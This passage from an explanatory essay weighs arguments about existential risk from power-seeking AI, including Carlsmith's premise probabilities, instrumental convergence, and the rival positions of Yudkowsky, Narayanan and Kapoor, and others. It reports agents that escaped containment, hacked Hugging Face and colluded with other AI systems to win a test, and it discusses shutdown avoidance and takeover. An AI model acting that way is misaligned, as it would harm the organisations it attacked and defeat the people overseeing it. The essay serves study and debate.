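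| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
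| Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his total to 5% and warned that it was unstable. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He had probably become more worried about at least one later step, since raising the feasibility premise alone to 100% would bring the total only to 7.9%.

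Timescale affects the argument through the 2070 deadline, which matters most for feasibility. The estimate also depends on the kind of AI that has to arrive by then. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, but artificial general intelligence a 40% chance of arriving by the same date.

Agency enters the argument through the description of APS systems, and so affects the claim about incentives to build them. AlphaGo makes plans, but it isn't strategically aware because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify as an APS system either, unless it chooses its words to advance some objective. But a group of narrow programs can qualify together, for example if one proposes plans for a company, another predicts the earnings from each plan and a third judges whether it is legal. Together they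 pursue the goal of running the company, although none of them does so alone. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two different things, and Carlsmith averaged them.

The definition of harm enters the argument through the catastrophe premise. Carlsmith broadly follows Ord and defines an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach. He includes only disempowerment that AI systems impose on people, so the argument would not cover a handover of power that people knowingly chose, even if it turned out badly.

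Readers can easily miss this definition. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, write that Carlsmith doesn't define existential risk and focuses on disempowerment that leads to extinction. But his argument doesn't require anyone to die, and he thinks an AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful products. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction. That would turn the catastrophe premise into a factual question about whether disempowered people would survive.

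### Changing one definition at a time

The changes below are illustrations, not anyone's forecasts. Each changes one of Carlsmith's original figures and leaves the other five alone.

| Change | Who might make it | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe falls from 95% to 30% | Someone who thinks a future run by AI would probably be good | 1.6% |
| Incentives fall from 80% to 30% | Someone who counts only systems with firm, lasting goals as agents | 1.9% |
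| Feasibility rises from 65% to 95% | Someone who sets a later deadline | 7.5% |

Each of the first two changes cuts the total to roughly a third, while the later deadline raises it by about half. Making the first two changes together gives 0.6%, so these illustrative estimates span a twelvefold range.

These definitions can lower the total probability much further than they can raise it. Even if feasibility, incentives and catastrophe were all certain, Carlsmith's other three probabilities would multiply to only 10.4%. Someone who gets 50% must therefore disagree with him about how hard alignment is, how much damage failures will do or whether people can stop them. But a zero for any premise makes the total zero. Someone who is sure that AI successors would be as valuable as humans can accept everything Carlsmith predicts and still put the existential risk from power-seeking AI at zero.

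A new definition would usually change more than one figure. If only systems with firm, lasting goals count as agents, companies may have less reason to build them, but the ones they do build should be harder to align and more likely to seek power. Suppose the figure for incentives falls to 30%, while alignment difficulty rises to 70% and high-impact failures to 80%. The total is then 4.1%, compared with 1.9% if only the incentives figure changes. A later deadline has mixed effects, since it allows more time both for alignment research and for things to go wrong.

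A lower estimate of the risk from power-seeking doesn't mean that AI is safer overall. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes several that don't depend on AI having goals, such as the argument that AI will help people develop other dangerous technologies. Doubting that companies will build agents is no reason to lower one's estimate of that danger.

The superforecasters' answers show how much definitions matter. Multiplied together, their estimates give a total about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's. If they had accepted his 95% for catastrophe, their total would have been 0.5%, still only about a tenth of his. The largest gap is over disempowerment, where his figure is eight times theirs. This disagreement is mainly factual, about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of control. It could also be partly verbal, because "disempowerment"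 is ambiguous too. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses of the word and argues that many forms of disempowerment would fall well short of existential catastrophe.

### From having goals to seeking power

The argument relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful, such as surviving, gaining resources and preventing changes to their own goals. Carlsmith gives an early example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of simple AI systems to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place because controlling these objects helped them win.

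Most people don't devote their lives to gaining power, which seems to count against the power-seeking argument. Carlsmith answers that gaining power usually takes more effort than it is worth to them. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. A highly capable AI might find some kinds of power as easy to get as that check.

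Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that the effort a takeover requires matters but doubts it would often be low enough. She writes that taking over the universe would help her find romance, but would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. An AI would find a takeover easier than she would, but nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be the best way to pursue an ordinary goal. Many goals are also too short-term to justify a takeover. For example, a player who wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources.

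Grace's more basic objection is that "goal-directed" is ambiguous. In the strict sense, a goal-directed system maximizes utility, always choosing whatever best serves a single measure of how good outcomes are. Such a system has a reason to control anything that might affect the result, potentially every resource in the universe. But companies might be satisfied with what Grace calls weak pseudo-agents, which make a result more likely without searching for every possible way to achieve it. A household robot might tidy up by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would clean the house but would not tend to look for strange new methods or redesign itself.

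Market pressure may even favor weak pseudo-agents. If utility maximizers are as hard to control as the risk argument assumes, they will also cause smaller unwanted side effects that customers notice, which gives customers a reason to buy less extreme systems.

Carlsmith's definition avoids part of this objection. He doesn't assume that APS systems maximize utility, only that they plan and understand power well enough for people to predict their behavior on that basis. A reader of Grace's post argued that competition will favor stronger agents, because an AI that tries to be the best possible investor will earn more than one that behaves like a human investor.

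Grace imagines an AI that makes strategic plans to increase Walmart's profits but never tries to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't build it to behave that way. This AI could easily meet Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. Including it in that category supports a high estimate for incentives, since companies would want it, but a lower estimate for alignment difficulty, since it doesn't seek power. The argument goes wrong if someone has this kind of AI in mind when estimating incentives but a power-seeking one when estimating the danger. Carlsmith says this kind of confusion is one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

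Grace also applies the argument to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from human welfare and can do things that no individual can. Yet few people think corporations will end humanity. Carlsmith replies that companies still depend on human abilities and answer partly to human values. Grace would say that the argument then has to state those differences explicitly. Carlsmith's premises do so only in part, because they require systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power but don't say how independent of human help the systems must be.

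Despite her objections, Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. She rejects only the view that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

### What the theorems about power prove

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for power-seeking needs much more than the usefulness of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

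- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would actually pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the last claim, but many statements of instrumental convergence support only the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

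Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a situation as the average value an agent could get from it across many possible goals:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value − immediate reward)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. Subtracting the immediate reward means only the ability to influence the future counts as power. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

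Turner and colleagues proved that, in their model, an agent tends to have more power in situations with more options, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the states, and being switched off gets the highest value in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off.

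Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower humanity. An agent whose only goal is to save the whales would also prefer to keep its options open.

He also thinks the theorems would allow an absurdly easy solution. If we add 96 states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep forever, bringing the total to 100, counting sheep comes out best in 96% of the possible assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep, and nobody would need to fear them. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all 96 states alike because they are practically the same. But then the number of options no longer predicts what an agent will do, which undermines the argument about shutdown as well.

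Thorstad's deepest objection is that training doesn't pick values at random. Someone who meets an old woman at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four options are crimes, but most people are still unlikely to commit one.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow shows that rational agents would be biased toward preserving their desires and leaving less to chance, even if those desires were chosen at random. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow explained that an early choice that opens up more options is favored because more plans include it, but disfavored because those plans are less predictable. Gallow had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a given case. Southan, Ward and Semler reject even the bias toward preserving goals, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental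 rationality doesn't require agents to keep the goals they have. If they are right, one common reason to expect AI to resist retraining is weaker than it seems.

Defenders of the theorems point to later work. In one forum discussion, Elstner conceded that Turner's results are about whole collections of possible agents, but said that Victoria Krakovna's extension applies more directly to individual trained agents. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to such extensions too. Carlsmith's argument doesn't need a theorem, since he presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. It could be false if, for example, training taught systems never to consider plans that involve seeking power. Carlsmith finds that hard to rely on, because such a system would have to keep overlooking useful plans it could recognize.

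The next disagreement is about what training produces. Thorstad thinks language models understand human values too well to make the crude mistakes in classic examples. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do during a difficult task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so despite recognizing that it was unethical.

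### Does multiplying six steps make the answer too low?

An argument with six fairly likely premises can have an unlikely conclusion. If someone gives each premise a probability of 80%, multiplying them gives 26%, compared with 51% for three premises. People who are reluctant to go above 80% for any single claim will therefore get lower probabilities from longer arguments.

People who estimate the probability of each premise may forget that each estimate should assume the earlier premises are true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, two dangerous steps each have a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the chance that both happen is 41%, because the first step happening is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the second more likely.

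A low risk estimate can also imply a strong claim. In a forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger pointed out that a 5% risk of such a disaster by 2070 means 95% confidence that it won't happen, which seemed to him far too confident.

Carlsmith replied in the same discussion that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to be true. He also tried other versions of the argument. One has three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe. In another, he estimated the chance that things go well at each step, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

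He accepts one version of the objection. A power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, for example if someone built it out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

The superforecasters' overall figure for all six premises was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their median answers. This gap is some evidence of bias, but multiplying medians can produce a gap like this even if no forecaster makes a mistake. For example, three forecasters might give two premises probabilities of 100% and 10%, 10% and 100%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying these medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own overall probabilities are 10%, 10% and 1%, which have a median of 10%.

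Multiplying probabilities can also bias a risk estimate upward. If humanity's survival required six safeguards to all work, and each had an 80% chance of working, multiplying would give a 26% chance of survival. A forecaster can check for bias in either direction by also estimating the conclusion directly and investigating any large difference between the two results.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

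APS systems look more feasible now than they did in 2021. AI agents can work for days without help and have hacked a real company. Their judgment is often poor, but Carlsmith's deadline is still more than forty years away. His threshold is also lower than artificial general intelligence, because an APS system only has to beat the best humans at some powerful tasks.

The evidence on incentives supports the same conclusion. Companies market agents partly on how long they can work alone, so a figure as low as 30% is now defensible only under a strict definition of agency.

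The Hugging Face attack is also relevant to how difficult alignment is. The agents escaped from a contained environment, hacked and coordinated illicitly with other AI systems, all of which are on Carlsmith's list of possible power-seeking behavior. This supports Thorstad's second claim, that agents will pursue some kinds of power, but not his third, because the agents seem to have been pursuing a passing score rather than lasting control over people. Carlsmith expected ordinary tests to reveal many such problems before deployment, but California alleges that OpenAI missed this one until Hugging Face reported it.

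There is less evidence about the next two premises. No failure of this kind has come close to causing $1 trillion in damage. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that none would, partly because he expected earlier incidents to serve as warnings. California's lawsuit is one response to such a warning, but it is too early to know whether responses like this will be enough. On disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence for one step toward catastrophe doesn't by itself support the whole path. An AI that can break into a company's computers might still be unable to defeat governments trying to stop it.

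None of this evidence bears directly on the catastrophe premise, which Carlsmith describes as largely a matter of ethics. That is one reason he didn't defer to the superforecasters' 40%. New facts, such as whether AI systems are conscious or would let people live, could still change some people's answers. But someone who values self-government for its own sake could keep the figure at 95% whatever AI systems turned out to be like.

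## The main positions and the definitions each relies on

Most people who argue about AI defend a general position that combines views on what counts as harm, whether AI is an agent and how soon its effects will come, rather than arguing one premise at a time as Carlsmith does. The table describes six such positions. People who share a position still disagree about details, and some hold parts of several.

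| Position | What it counts as harm | Is AI an agent? | Timescale | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain extinction | The death of everyone | Yes, with goals nobody chose | Soon after superintelligence, whenever that comes | Nobody should build superintelligence |
| Serious but uncertain risk | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Increasingly | Years to decades | The risk justifies slowing down and doing far more safety work |
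| Normal technology | Accidents, misuse and slow damage to society | No, it is a tool that people can keep under control | Decades | Catastrophic misalignment is speculative, and society should prepare for many kinds of harm |
| Present harms first | Discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and concentrated power | No, people and companies act through it | Now | Extinction by rogue AI should not be a global priority |
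| No dangerous goals | Misuse, errors and concentrated power | Only in pursuit of objectives that people set | Superintelligence is not close | Fears of extinction are exaggerated |
| Worthy successors | The loss of intelligence or value, not of humans as such | Yes, and perhaps one that matters morally | Decades to centuries | Replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe |

### Near-certain extinction

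Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base the prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on how developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until its answers score well, without writing goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing something instead of crafting it. Clearer Thinking's interview with Soares, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), covers the "alien drives" that such training could produce.

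Their main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and one result was a taste for sugar, which led our ancestors to energy-rich food. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A superintelligence might likewise end up wanting something only loosely related to what its training rewarded. Whatever it wanted, it could probably use the energy and materials that people need to live.

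Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident partly because they think people would get only one attempt at controlling superintelligence. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a control method would have to work the first time anyone relied on it with a system able to kill everyone. Both therefore want an international ban.

The comparison with evolution is also the easiest part of the argument to challenge. Natural selection could not examine a brain and correct it, whereas developers can test a model, study its internal workings and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a capable system could behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to. That could happen, but to be nearly certain of catastrophe, one must expect every check to fail. They give better reasons to expect unwanted goals than to expect that nobody could detect those goals in time.

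### Serious but uncertain risk

Bengio, Hinton and many researchers at the leading AI companies accept much of this reasoning, but with less confidence. They worry about a permanent loss of control as well as extinction, and think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. Turner, who put the chance of extinction within ten years at one in three, added that "it depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes. He proposed slowing only the largest training runs.

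Several of them have changed their minds about the remedy since 2023. Bengio now thinks he knows how to build capable agents safely. Hinton suggested at a conference in August 2025 that AI might need something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. By September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were backing calls to slow AI down, according to *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026).

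This position doesn't depend on a specific account of how AI would take over. Engineers who saw a 5% chance that a new bridge would collapse would not open it, and nobody has shown that the risk from superintelligence is below 5%. The less anyone understands these systems, the harder it is to justify a very low estimate of the risk.

Many of the people who give these warnings are also building the technology. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, defends doing both. It says that thinking AI can be built without risk is hubris or insanity, but also describes AI as one of the best ways for humanity to advance. Samrat X and Sharma suspect that the companies' warnings may be self-serving, yet think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Hinton and Bengio also give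 these warnings, though Hinton left Google in 2023 and Bengio works for a university and a non-profit.

The probabilities are a bigger weakness, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to check a figure of 10% against. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. But refusing to give a number doesn't remove the problem, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess about the risk.

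### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but gradually and under human direction.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of an AI method from the development of products that use it, their adoption, and the slow reorganization of work around them. Electric power stations had existed for nearly 40 years before electricity clearly raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. AI may be following the same path. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

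"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can limit an AI's power without perfectly aligning its goals. Operators can audit it, monitor it, restrict what it can access and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Organizations also give systems responsibility in stages. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

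Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they consider. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero, and they think research could establish this. The asteroid YR4 was a similar case. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Unless it was deflected, it was either going to hit or not, and better measurements settled which. A risk that is speculative in this sense is not necessarily small, and 2% was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid until those measurements came in.

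They worry more about inequality, surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Their analysis excludes military AI, so their conclusion doesn't cover a war started by autonomous weapons.

Their position has shifted on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that it held "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. That September, Narayanan wrote that people could lose control if AI improved itself without any human involvement, and that governments would do better to regulate this than the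 amount of computing power companies use.

The best argument for the position is that people must make many decisions before AI changes the world, and each decision is a chance to prevent harm. The keynote offers some recent support. Over about two years, AI agents became far more accurate on the tasks in Narayanan's tests, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, which gives businesses good reason to hesitate before trusting them with important work.

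But AI can also do harm before anyone adopts it. *AI as Normal Technology* locates both benefits and risks mainly in deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. The break-in did limited damage, which fits the view that ordinary defenses can cope. However, it weakens the claim that the speed of AI development matters little for safety, because the harm didn't depend on customers buying the agents or organizations redesigning their work.

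### Present harms and corporate power

Some critics who put present harms first object to the project of building artificial general intelligence. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace that project to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the project harms marginalized people and centralizes power, while talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems that have well-defined tasks and that people can test properly.

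Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues are less hostile to the industry in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*. One of them is a vice president at Google. They accept that a superintelligence could in principle cause extinction but consider it extremely unlikely. When one species has wiped out another, they write, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. AI does none of these today. It depends on people for power, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive. That would change only if machines could do everything from mining to chip-making, and people would see each step coming.

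Richards and colleagues mainly argue that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and some rules against rogue AI could hinder work on other problems. Restricting the release of AI models, for example, might make companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies. They compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God, because an infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero.

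Most of the researchers who are worried don't rely on tiny probabilities and enormous futures, so the comparison works only against those who do. If only the eight billion people alive today count, a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, which could reasonably rank below many present problems. A 10% chance amounts to 800 million. The argument about priorities therefore depends on the judgment that extinction is extremely unlikely, and that judgment depends on how long AI will need people. A superintelligence could cooperate with people for as long as it needed them and then stop.

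The argument about corporate power doesn't have this weakness, because it holds whatever the chance of extinction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why anyone lets private companies shape the human future, whether or not AI kills us. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a related story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its makers can keep people safe. These arguments are about who benefits from the warnings, so someone can accept them all and still think the danger is real.

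### Doubt that AI will have dangerous goals

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but rejects their conclusion. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as competitive social animals, not because they are intelligent. AI has no such history, so it would not seek dominance unless someone gave it that drive. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but thinks engineers can choose their objectives and build in limits. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company developing an alternative to today's language models, which he thinks will not lead to human-level intelligence.

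Klainerman reaches a similar verdict in October 2026 because he doubts that AI will improve itself into superintelligence. Today's systems get better at objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word. He asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. He also compares self-improving AI to attempts to create life in a laboratory. After seventy years, chemists can make many of a cell's parts but cannot get them to sustain one another. AI systems can likewise improve parts of their own software, but only within tests that people have designed.

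OpenAI's 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, did not change Klainerman's mind. The solution reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents. Klainerman calls it technically impressive but says it teaches us little about real fluids. He distinguishes proving a theorem from inventing the concepts that make it worth proving. He thinks the urgent dangers come from errors, failures of control, and people who use AI to concentrate power, manipulate others or avoid responsibility, none of which requires AI to have ambitions of its own.

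LeCun and Zador's argument is strong against the idea that any intelligent being must want to rule, but weaker against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an inborn drive. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so only to get a passing score.

Klainerman's argument has a different gap, because an AI could be very dangerous without inventing a new science if it were good enough at hacking, persuasion or military planning. Carlsmith's premises require only that kind of ability. The analogy with biology is also uncertain, because programmers can copy and test software far faster than chemists can assemble cells.

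Someone can doubt superintelligence and still worry about AI. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls for government intervention because he thinks the pursuit of superintelligence leads companies to run reckless experiments.

### AI as a worthy successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, gave a more recent version of this view in a podcast interview in September 2025. He argued that humanity has no single government or shared plan, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He concluded that AI will inevitably succeed humanity,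 and that people can choose to regard it as their offspring and be proud of it.

The moral case rests on the claim that species does not matter in itself. If a being thinks, feels and cares about others, the fact that it is made of silicon seems a poor reason to value its life less. Most parents do not think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and run the world differently.

Children usually inherit much of their parents' outlook, but AI successors might not, and they might not even be conscious. An inevitable outcome isn't necessarily a good one, since death is inevitable and most people still try to postpone it. The comparison with children also ignores how the succession happens, because parents killed by their children lose something that parents who grow old and die do not.

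### Disagreements that are mainly about words

The dispute over whether AI is "normal" is partly about the word itself, since both sides could be describing the same world. Suppose that in 2045 AI does most of the world's office and laboratory work under human supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor could call that normal, since people are in charge and the change took decades. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that AI this capable would be futuristic however gradually it arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but chose "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is an exception to history. Watters (2026) also objects to the word in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, but from a position more critical of AI.

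"Superintelligence" causes similar problems. In September 2026 President Trump proposed calling the most advanced AI "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such language misdirects public concern and derails policy. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the term where they can, because they think a person and the AI they use should count as one intelligence. By that definition, AI can hardly be more intelligent than people who use it. A worried researcher can accept this and still ask whether AI acting alone could defeat those people.

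Narayanan is also closer to people who fear disempowerment than the word "normal" suggests. In his July 2026 keynote, he said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democracy. People who warn of gradual disempowerment largely agree, but they disagree with him about how likely such a future is and how hard it would be to prevent.

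Several positions recommend similar technology for very different reasons. Klainerman wants powerful tools instead of machines that surpass us in everything, Gebru and Torres want systems for defined tasks, and Bengio's original Scientist AI would only have answered questions.

### Disagreements about facts and values

The "normal technology" and "takeover" positions lead to different predictions. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view that superintelligence is imminent into three claims: AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and those systems will transform the world soon afterward. Narayanan thinks a form of the first claim is possible but denies that it leads to the other two. For example, a new drug may need clinical trials that last 10–15 years, and a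 smarter AI cannot run them inside a computer.

This reply works well for benefits that depend on hospitals, factories and regulators, but it doesn't cover anyone who can act without their cooperation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. The same would be true of an AI that had escaped human control. Slow adoption offers no protection against either, so safety depends on whether defenders can keep up.

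The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but not their confidence about safety. Thompson (2026) rightly says that the debate about "normal" is "so much more than a war over a word". Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, such as better security for hospitals and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They oppose broad restrictions on AI models, partly because adversaries can match the leading models within months. Someone who expects an AI takeover would answer that resilience can't save people from a system that can defeat every defense, and that even a few months' delay could be valuable.

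Each side's favored policy could make the other's feared outcome more likely. Making powerful models widely available would prevent a few companies from controlling them, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody can take back. According to the guide, there is therefore probably no coherent middle ground between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, the guide says, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

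Some of their predictions are testable. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that raised far more for charity than professional fundraisers would not clearly refute the prediction about persuasion, since people often give money away willingly. A better test would involve something people really don't want to do, which is hard to arrange ethically.

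Yudkowsky and Bengio use similar definitions but disagree about facts. Both count extinction as a harm and expect current training to produce dangerous goals. They differ over whether anyone can find a safe method in time. Richards and colleagues disagree with both about how soon AI could survive without people.

The successor view is different because its holders may expect the same outcome as Yudkowsky. Someone who hopes for AI successors and someone who dreads them could agree that conscious machines will replace humanity by 2100 and still disagree about whether to prevent it.

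## How researchers map the disagreement

Sorting people into positions takes judgment, because few state every definition they rely on. Researchers avoided this problem in the 2023 adversarial collaboration and the 2025 Delphi study by asking people directly. Others work from what people have already written, or from a model of how the future could go. These methods can include people who would never answer a survey, but the researchers have to decide which differences matter.

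### A review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues studied what academics assume when they write about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They cut these to 110 by checking the abstracts and then to 81 by reading the papers. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81, using a shared list of questions about how the paper defines AI, how it treats time and probability, and which background conditions it mentions.

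Many researchers treat AI as a rival to people or expect it to become conscious. A few avoid defining AI and ask what needs protecting. Bajgar and Horenovsky, for example, start from rights such as life, property and freedom from torture, some of which a self-driving car could violate as easily as a superintelligence could.

Bareis and colleagues found that authors very often calculate dates and probabilities when discussing timescales. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculate that building AI agents out of language models could cut the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues object that such numbers make guesses look objective and push readers toward action, though a figure as reassuring as 0.05% seems less likely to push readers to act. Bareis and colleagues also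 criticize authors who describe general intelligence as arriving suddenly but don't say what warning signs to look for.

Thorstad and Leggett are among the few who consider what AI itself depends on. Thorstad describes physical limits on making chips smaller, and Leggett compares runaway AI to a corporate market that already manipulates people for profit.

Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a heuristic, a set of questions to ask of any text about existential risk from AI. They include:

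- Does the author use success at games and benchmarks as evidence of general progress?
- Does the author switch from AI to artificial general intelligence, and explain how one would become the other?
- Does the author treat the risk as something people can calculate?
- Does the author consider who owns the AI and what infrastructure it needs?
- Does the author, or their employer, have an interest in drawing attention to AI?

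These are good questions for optimists too. A company that promises superintelligence and endless wealth within five years could fail most of them.

Bareis and colleagues ran their search before Kulveit and colleagues published their 2025 work on gradual disempowerment, which is largely about wages, taxes and institutions. The choice of databases also limits the review because, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and reports. They kept only papers mainly about existential risk, so a critic who wrote about AI and corporate power without using that term would probably not appear. This may partly explain why they found so little social science.

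They started from a critical position and set out to find omissions. They report what "many" or "almost no" papers do without giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether 20 papers mention consciousness or 50. They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of today's, than to plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritize. The review doesn't establish this, because a catastrophe could still happen even if an author's argument for it ignores the supply of chips.

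### Three arguments against existential risk

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that people who doubt that AI poses an existential risk mostly make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, so they restated three popular arguments as explicit premises and checked each one. They don't claim that any particular critic would accept the result.

The distraction argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies focus discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.
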